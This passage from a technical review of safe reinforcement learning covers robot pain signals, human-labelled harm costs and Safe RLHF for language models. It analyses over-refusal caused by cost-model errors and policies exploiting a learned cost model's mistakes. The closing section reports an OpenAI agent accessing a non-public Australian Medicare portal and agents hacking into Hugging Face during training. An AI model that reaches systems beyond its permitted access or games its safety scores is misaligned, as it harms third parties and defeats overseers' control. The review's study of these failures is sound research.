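Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, distinguished between using a pain signal as an input to the policy about the robot's present state and using it as a punishment subtracted from the reward. They trained networks to find joint movements that bring a robot's hand to a target. Adding nociception as an input reduced the error, the amount of nociception and the number of movements needed. Punishment, as researchers usually apply it, could make all three worse.

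This fits the later results of Mani and colleagues, who also gave the policy information about danger as an input. Such an input lets the policy respond differently in dangerous and safe situations, whereas a punishment indicates only that something went badly, not where the danger lies.

Penalising force can also stop a robot from learning tasks that require contact. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalised a robot hand for excessive impact. With the penalty alone, the hand learned to avoid touching anything. They then added a reward for surprise. The most effective version had the hand predict the impact penalty and gave it a bonus when the prediction was wrong, which led it to explore contact while staying gentle.

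The learned prediction in that method resembles a safety critic but is used for the opposite purpose, because errors in the estimate draw the robot toward contacts it can't yet predict well. The method is close to what Seo and colleagues proposed for collecting data in uncertain states, and it is reasonable only when a wrong prediction leads to nothing worse than a light knock.

*MaxPain*, an algorithm by Elfwing and Seymour, goes furthest in separating harm from reward. In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), they argue that a learner which treats punishment as negative reward makes best-case predictions about both. It assumes that its next action will be the best one available, so a state with one excellent action and one disastrous action looks excellent. MaxPain therefore learns punishment separately and assumes the worst next action:

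$$Q_{\text{pain}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[p + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{pain}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $p$ is the punishment received. The policy then weighs this estimate against the ordinary estimate of reward.

In the cup example, with a discount of 0.9, MaxPain gives carrying on at the edge of the shelf a pain value of 0.18 and taking the short way 0.162, whatever the robot's policy is. Retreating from the edge gets $0.9 \times 0.162$, or about 0.146, because the robot might go back and carry on. Retreating therefore has about four fifths the pain value of carrying on. A reachability critic is based on the opposite assumption, that the robot will retreat if it can.

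Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a version of a standard task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. MaxPain learned more safely than the usual method, especially early in training. A worst-case estimate suits that period because the robot's next action is then least likely to be its best one. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for a skilled policy, and the designer still has to choose how much weight to give it.

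### Learning how fast a body wears

Many bodies fail through gradual wear rather than a single event such as a collision. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) asks what an agent can learn about such wear when it has only one body and one life. This is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and all its results come from simulation.

The body has an integrity $M$ that falls as it works:

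$$M_{t+1} = M_t - \frac{d(a_t, M_t)}{\kappa} .$$

Here $d$ is the wear caused by the work $a_t$, and $\kappa$ is the body's resistance to wear, which differs between bodies. The agent never observes $\kappa$ and could learn it only from how quickly its own body deteriorates. Maass proves that two possible values of $\kappa$ become distinguishable only in proportion to the wear the body has already accumulated.

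Suppose a day's work reduces a weak body's integrity by 0.1% and a strong one's by 0.05%, and the agent can detect a difference of 2 percentage points. It needs 40 days to find out which body it has, by which time a weak body has lost 4%. If the agent works half as hard, it needs 80 days, and a weak body still loses 4%.

How much this matters depends on the sensor. When the simulation included the noise and individual differences in sensitivity that Maass took from human pain studies, a statistical model given everything the agent observes explained at most 4% of the variation in wear resistance. When the noise and differences were removed, the felt signal alone explained 63% to 75%. Maass acknowledges that a robot with a precise wear gauge could therefore learn its own wear rate before losing much.

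The main simulation follows the knees of floor layers from age 16 to 65. The agent receives a pain signal that rises with the load on the knee and fades when it does other work. It chooses the most productive mix of work that keeps this signal under a ceiling, and it treats work it has no record of as painless. As a result, when laying floors on its knees becomes too painful, the agent switches to laying carpet instead of gentler work. Laying carpet is nearly as productive as its previous work and nearly as hard on the knees.

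If the agent keeps all its readings, it soon records damage from laying carpet too and moves on to gentler work. If it keeps only its latest readings, it loses the record of damage from laying floors once it stops, and it goes back to that work. In the simulation, an agent that kept only its latest readings returned to heavy work 6.6 times in an average career, while an agent with a full memory never did.

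| How the simulated floor layer works | Working life ends at | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no felt signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Felt signal, latest readings only | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Felt signal with memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares its knees from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| Best fixed schedule for a long career | 61.6 | 35.3 |

The first three rows support the claim that a pain-like signal helps mainly when the agent remembers it. The signal and memory together add 4.4 years, but without memory the signal adds only about one year. Even that gain is uncertain, because it varies between 0.5 and 1.0 depending on how the program chooses between equally good plans. An agent that discards every reading before its next decision gains nothing.

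Of 2,000 simulated bodies, 69% worked longer with the signal and memory, and none worked for less time. However, 23% produced less over their working lives.

Maass compares the agent without a signal to people with Charcot arthropathy, in which a joint deteriorates after it loses pain sensation. These patients keep putting weight on an injured joint, while someone with normal sensation may protect the same injury for decades. The comparison makes the model's first step plausible because these patients know in general that injuries need rest but still don't rest enough without pain.

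Maass cites clinical literature on diabetic patients who lack sensation but analyses no patient data. Diabetes also harms blood vessels and bone, so these patients differ from healthy people in more than their lack of pain. The comparison is also about feeling pain, whereas most of the simulated gain comes from remembering it, so these patients can't show what happens to someone who feels pain and forgets it.

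### When a rule or a cautious guess does better

The last two rows of the table weaken the case for the felt signal. A worker who feels nothing but spares the knees from the first day lasts about two years longer than the one who feels and remembers. Another fixed schedule, chosen for output, also beat the remembering worker on output, at 37.0. Maass excludes these comparisons from the main claim because someone new to the trade doesn't know which work is gentlest. That is fair for a lone individual, but a robot's manufacturer usually knows which movements load which joints and can write that into a rule.

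A rule can even make the pain signal harmful. When Maass limited how much any worker could kneel, whether or not the worker felt pain, the agent with signal and memory worked a year less on average, and 44% of bodies lost working time. Maass argues that real floor layers limit their kneeling partly because it hurts, so the rule gives the agent without pain a benefit that pain produced.

Training across many bodies has a similar effect to a rule. An agent that had practised on a large population of simulated knees reached age 59.2 without the signal. Adding the signal gained only 0.65 years and slightly reduced output. Before the run, Maass had predicted a gain of at least two years, and reports that the prediction failed.

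In the machine simulations, memory helped when each machine in a fleet had a hidden defect that made one kind of work dangerous. Trained agents with both the signal and memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. Maass took the rate at which incidents escalate from field data on disk drives, but designed the rest of the simulation to meet the conditions under which the theory predicts a benefit. With a different training method, agents without the explicit memory also avoided losses, apparently by inferring their past choices from other inputs.

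A simulated care robot gave the opposite result, doing worse when a memory was added to the pain signal. It stayed in certified service for about 51 months with no pain signal, 323 with the signal and 289 with both the signal and a memory. This robot could calculate the strain of every activity, even those it had never tried, from its motor readings and a known table of loads. It didn't need to find the gentlest work by trial and error, so remembering past pain only made it too cautious.

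The floor layer's trouble began with its guess that untried work is harmless, whereas a conservative critic assumes the opposite. Maass also varied this starting guess. Memory of having been hurt accounted for about three quarters of the benefit when the agent expected no harm from untried work, and 60% when it expected the harm typical of the trade. Memory stopped adding anything once the starting guess reached a level somewhere between 1 and 1.5 times the typical harm. The total benefit hardly changed, so in this model a cautious first guess can replace the memory, but the agent still needs to feel the load on its own knee.

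## Harm labelled by people, in control tasks and language models

Pain-like signals depend on a sensor, but no sensor registers that a driver cut in too sharply or that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, so a person has to supply the damage signal. People are slow, and they often judge an attempt as a whole without marking the step that went wrong, so the learning method has to work out which step it was.

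### Finding the step responsible

Low, Gong and Kumar give the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A fixed limit on time spent outside the lane would treat both cases alike, but a person who watches the whole drive can still accept or reject it. Their method, TraCeS, learns from these judgments without being given a cost for each step or a limit on the total cost.

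TraCeS assumes that a violation is permanent, so nothing the robot does later makes a rejected attempt acceptable again. A neural network reads the record of an attempt step by step and gives each step $t$ a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the attempt is still acceptable at the end is the product

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \prod_t f_t .$$

Suppose the five steps of a short carry get the factors 1, 0.99, 0.6, 0.95 and 1. The product is 0.56, and the third step causes most of the drop. Training uses no label for that step and only adjusts the network so that the product is high for accepted carries and low for rejected ones. Every carry includes picking up the cup, so a low factor for the pickup would wrongly lower the product for accepted carries. If fast swings occur mainly in rejected carries, a low factor for them improves the predictions. But if the robot always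 grips hard in the same carries in which it swings fast, the labels don't show which of the two led to the rejection, and the network may give low factors to steps with a hard grip instead.

The cost of a step is $-\log f_t$, which is 0.51 for the third step. The designer chooses $d$, the share of attempts that should be acceptable, and a standard algorithm for constrained problems keeps the average total cost below $-\log d$. Low and colleagues usually set $d$ to 0.9, which makes the limit 0.105.

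This limit is stricter than requiring an average score of 0.9. If the network gives one attempt in ten a score of 0.001 and the rest a score of 1, the average score is 0.9. But each rejected attempt has a cost of 6.9, so the average cost is 0.69, more than six times the limit. With these scores, the limit would allow only about 1.5% of attempts to be unacceptable.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assigns blame more crudely. A person or a program labels a segment of an attempt unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. The method then gives every state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on those labels. A state counts as unsafe if it appears more often in segments labelled unsafe than in segments labelled safe. The method avoids modelling a segment's safety as the product of its states' probabilities of being safe, because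 that product becomes tiny over long segments and makes training unstable. For example, a hundred states that each have a 90% chance of being safe give a product of about 0.00003.

Suppose a robot often crosses a harmless stretch of floor just before a dangerous shelf. If 60 of the 100 segments that include the floor also include an accident, the classifier marks the floor as unsafe. Shorter segments reduce this error, but only labelling every step is sure to remove it. Chirra and colleagues prove that the error can only overstate cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes consistent labels that cover every state and action.

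They also report that a learned cost function can train a robot with a different body without new labels. This makes sense because the labels describe which states are unsafe. A robot's chance of reaching those states depends on its body, so the new robot still has to learn its own critic.

### Testing labels against a known cost

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which robots move under a speed limit or stay within boundaries. Each step that breaks the rule adds 1 to a hidden cost, and an attempt becomes unacceptable when its total exceeds 25. In the main experiments the simulator computed the verdicts from this cost, so the results don't show how well people label, but what the policy learned can be compared with the true cost.

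The average true cost of TraCeS stayed below 25 in all 12 tasks, after about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled attempts. With a simpler model, which estimates the cost of each step and the limit separately, the average true cost exceeded 25 in seven tasks. The table shows the average true cost in five of the tasks, with the task reward in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, given the true cost | Chirra and colleagues, given the limit | Separate estimates of cost and limit | Low and colleagues |
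|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 14.4 (3,313) | 5.8 (2,221) | 20.3 (3,097) | 19.5 (2,885) |
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | 2.1 (3,008) | 0.5 (2,469) | 99.7 (2,624) | 22.4 (2,373) |
| One-legged hopper | 29.1 (1,046) | 20.4 (1,578) | 284.2 (1,620) | 17.1 (1,611) |
| Two-legged walker | 10.3 (2,682) | 0.3 (2,798) | 16.7 (2,491) | 24.1 (2,211) |
| Car driving in a circle, level 1 | 23.5 (18.3) | 33.8 (14.3) | 28.2 (18.0) | 11.3 (17.4) |

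PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in five of the 12 tasks even though it had the true cost. It only has to keep the average cost at 25 and tends to oscillate around that value, while TraCeS has the stricter target described above. The result therefore doesn't mean that verdicts are more informative than the true cost.

An average below 25 also doesn't show that 90% of attempts were acceptable. If half the walker's attempts had a cost of 10 and the other half a cost of 38, the average would be 24, but half the attempts would be unacceptable. The published spreads measure variation between training runs, not between attempts, so they don't show what share of attempts was acceptable.

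The label counts can also understate the labelling required. In the 1,000-step tasks, the simulator gave a verdict every 20 steps, so one labelled attempt contains 50 verdicts, and the roughly 2,750 attempts for the two-legged runner contain about 137,000. A person would need to mark only the first checkpoint after the violation, but would still have to watch the attempt. The counts also exclude the labelled recordings used to train the network beforehand.

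The method was less reliable when each attempt received only one label, at the end. Low and colleagues tried this on four tasks with 5,000 labelled attempts each, and the average cost exceeded the limit in two, reaching 50.8 for the two-legged runner. Checkpoints seem to help more than extra attempts. With checkpoints and only 1,000 labelled attempts, the average cost stayed below 25 in all 12 tasks, although the walker lost a quarter of its reward.

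Both methods also select which attempts to label. Chirra and colleagues pick those with enough states that no evaluator has seen before, while Low and colleagues pick those whose predicted cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labels, choosing attempts at random raised the hopper's average cost from 18.0 to 31.1 and pushed the cost in one other task over the limit. Random choice was good enough in the remaining ten tasks.

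### Mistakes and disagreements

Low and colleagues ran one small experiment with a human annotator, who watched the two-legged runner and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. Each policy learned from 100 labelled attempts, without the task reward. The annotator then judged 30 new attempts per method without knowing which method produced each one. The robot stayed upright in 20 attempts with TraCeS, 15 with the method of Chirra and colleagues, and 10 with separate estimates of cost and limit. The difference between 20 and 15 could easily be chance. A fall is also easy to recognise, so two annotators would rarely have disagreed.

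Low and colleagues imitated unreliable labels by randomly reversing a share of the simulator's labels in four tasks. The hopper's average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with 5% of labels wrong, and to 49.0 with 20% wrong. The other three tasks stayed below 25 with up to 10% wrong, and two of them went slightly over at 20%. Reward also fell, by more than a third in one task at the highest error rate. Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise, which is fair for three of the tasks but not for the hopper.

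A designer can estimate how often annotators make random errors by having two people label the same attempts. If each independently gets 5% of verdicts wrong, they will agree on about 90% of attempts, and if each gets 20% wrong, on 68%. Real disagreement is rarely this random. Suppose one annotator rejects any carry within 10 cm of the shelf and another rejects only those within 2 cm. For a carry at 5 cm, half the labels are rejections, so the network learns a probability of 0.5. It would learn the same probability for a movement that breaks the cup half the time, even though the carry at 5 cm never breaks it.

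With $d$ at 0.9, the policy will mostly avoid the disputed distances, so in effect it follows the stricter annotator's labels, although nobody has decided that those labels are right. The setting $d$ is meant to control how often harm occurs, but here it also determines what counts as harm.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

Language models learn from human labels through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people give only one overall preference, they have to weigh a helpful but risky answer against a safe but useless one, and the label used to train the reward model doesn't record how they did so.

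Dai and colleagues separated the two judgements in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model $r$ learns from the first set of comparisons and a *cost model* $c$ from the second. The language model $\pi$ then solves a constrained problem, usually with a term that keeps it close to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau .$$

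Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer and $\tau$ the cost limit. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the new model's distribution over answers differs from the original's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on that difference. As in the robot methods, training adjusts a penalty weight on the cost.

The cost model scores a complete answer, so its role is closer to the damage signal's than to a safety critic's. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to requests that include images, estimates separate advantages for reward and cost during training. An advantage measures how much better or worse a choice is than the model's usual behaviour, and calculating it requires a critic that predicts future reward or cost.

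In a related dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023), helpfulness scores did not correlate significantly with whether annotators considered an answer safe, which was early evidence for judging helpfulness and safety separately. After Safe RLHF training of Alpaca-7B, a small language model, its answers to requests designed to provoke harm generally received lower cost scores. A fixed cost model assigned these scores, so they do not show how much the harm fell.

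Dai and colleagues collected data in three rounds. From the second round on, people also searched for requests that still made the model give harmful answers. Like the staged collisions in robotics, this search finds only the failures that somebody thinks to test for.

### Labelling harm that hasn't happened

When a robot drops a cup, the failure indicator records an event that happened, but an annotator who marks a chatbot's answer as harmful usually predicts what might happen if somebody followed it. For example, an answer might recommend mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. Nobody has breathed the gas when the annotator labels the answer, and the annotator may not know enough chemistry to notice the danger. The same answer may also warn one reader and help another hurt someone.

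The cost model therefore predicts a human's prediction of harm, and ordinary training checks neither prediction against what happens later. A robot's critic that rates a dangerous swing as harmless is corrected when the cup breaks. But if a cost model rates dangerous advice on cleaning products as harmless, it is corrected only if somebody reports the poisoning and someone else connects it with the answer.

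Annotators can use knowledge from outside the training process to mark an answer as dangerous before anyone acts on it, so nobody has to be harmed first. By contrast, a robot with only a failure indicator has to fail a few times. Labelling is limited by what annotators know and how much time they have to check each answer.

### Refusing too much

A chatbot can avoid harmful answers by refusing every request. Safe RLHF discourages this because the reward model should give a refusal a low helpfulness score. But errors in the cost model can still make refusal the better choice.

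Suppose a user asks how to kill weeds, and the cost model wrongly gives a useful answer a cost of 0.3. Refusing has a cost of 0 but earns 2 points less reward, so it scores better once the penalty weight rises above 6.7. The same weight applies to all requests, so a batch of dangerous ones can push it up and make the model refuse the question about weeds.

In control tasks, this kind of excess caution can be measured because the true cost is known. On the four-legged robot, the method of Chirra and colleagues had an average cost of only 5.8 against a limit of 25, and it earned a third less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. Their labelling method would be expected to cause this, since it marks some safe states as unsafe. On the walker, however, the cost was just 0.3 and the reward was slightly higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. Caution greatly reduces performance only where the best behaviour is close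 to the boundary between safe and unsafe, as it is for a chatbot asked about medicines or computer security.

Chirra and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their learned cost can't understate the true cost. A neural network trained on a limited number of labels doesn't meet those conditions, so the proof doesn't guarantee safety in practice. The car in the table, for example, had an average cost of 33.8.

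### Optimising against the cost model

Training favours answers with high reward and low *predicted* cost, so it can exploit the cost model's errors just as a robot's policy exploits a critic's. The clearest measured example among these experiments is the hopper trained on separate estimates of cost and limit. Its true cost averaged 284, more than 11 times the limit, while its reward was the highest in its row. With only 1,000 labelled attempts, the cost rose to 487 and the reward to 1,783.

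Low and colleagues suggest one possible reason: the labels don't determine the estimated limit or the estimated total cost, since adding 100 to both leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. We would expect high reward and high true cost if the policy had found behaviour that the model underestimates the cost of. But an inaccurate model could also produce this combination without the policy seeking out its errors, and the results varied enormously between training runs.

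For a chatbot, there is no true cost to compare with the cost model's estimates. If the model underrates the harm in some kind of answer and training makes the chatbot give more answers of that kind, the score improves while the answers get worse. Checking the result with the same model would not reveal the problem, and checking it with another model trained on the same labels might not either. People have to judge new answers, preferably people who didn't supply the original labels.

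The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term limits how much the trained model exploits errors in the cost model. Suppose the cost model misses the harm in a phrasing that the original model uses in one answer in 1,000. A model that always used this phrasing would have a divergence of at least $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this subtracts about 0.7 from the objective, so the phrasing must gain more than that elsewhere in the objective to be worth using. The term also penalizes adopting a rare but excellent answer, since it measures only distance from the original model.

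### Later versions of Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF constrains only the average cost. A model that gives 95 answers with a cost of 0 and five with a cost of 10 has the same average as one that gives 100 answers with a cost of 0.5, so both meet a limit of 0.5. Dai and colleagues also offer no formal guarantee that the trained model's average will stay within the limit. Chittepu and colleagues make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) and replace the constraint with one that should hold with a chosen probability.

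*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other approaches. RAD, also by Chittepu and colleagues, compares whole distributions of cost, so that a few very bad answers aren't averaged away. SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer, which makes it more like a robot's action filter than constrained training.

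Other methods change how the penalty weight is set. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* keeps an adjustable weight but updates its logarithm by an amount proportional to the weight, so a small weight changes slowly. In an invented example with a learning rate of 0.1 and a cost 0.5 above the limit, one update raises a weight of 10 to 16.5 but a weight of 0.1 only to 0.1005. If a model behaves well for a long time and the weight falls, the penalty will increase slowly when the model starts giving harmful answers again.

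These methods improve how training uses the cost, but a guarantee on the cost model's score limits harm only to the extent that the score reflects harm. If annotators missed the danger in the advice on cleaning products, a model can meet the constraint with 95% confidence and still give that advice.

### Harm discovered weeks later

An AI agent that browses websites and runs programs resembles a robot more than a chatbot does, because its actions affect things outside the conversation. Those actions can cause real harm during a task, but the people who could label the harm may not know about it.

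On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public statistics from a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) confirms the date and reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. The model was unreleased and under evaluation, but the portal it accessed was real. OpenAI says that the model was searching for answers and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

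| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent accessed the non-public statistics |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email |

The August and September details come from documents tabled in Australia's parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). About eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another four before it told the agency. The Australian government hadn't detected the access either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed it.

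In the cup example, the failure indicator changes 21 steps after the dangerous swing. If a training run contained an incident like the one in June, every update in the following eight weeks would treat the agent's actions as harmless unless another safeguard flagged them. Low and colleagues suggest collecting labels after deployment, as people identify failures. A critic can learn from such labels if the developer has kept complete records, but it can't undo what the agent did in the meantime.

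OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. A person who spent one minute on each of a billion runs would need about 1,900 years, so software has to choose which runs people see. Choosing the runs where a harm model's predictions are most uncertain, as TraCeS does, would miss a harmful run that the model confidently rates as harmless. A random sample would avoid this bias but would usually miss rare incidents. If one run in ten million contained a serious breach, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one.

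Someone also has to decide how serious the incident was. A yes/no label would give this access the same value as the theft of every patient's records. A graded label would distinguish the two, but OpenAI and Albanese might choose different grades. OpenAI stressed that it had found no access to patient records, while Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable".
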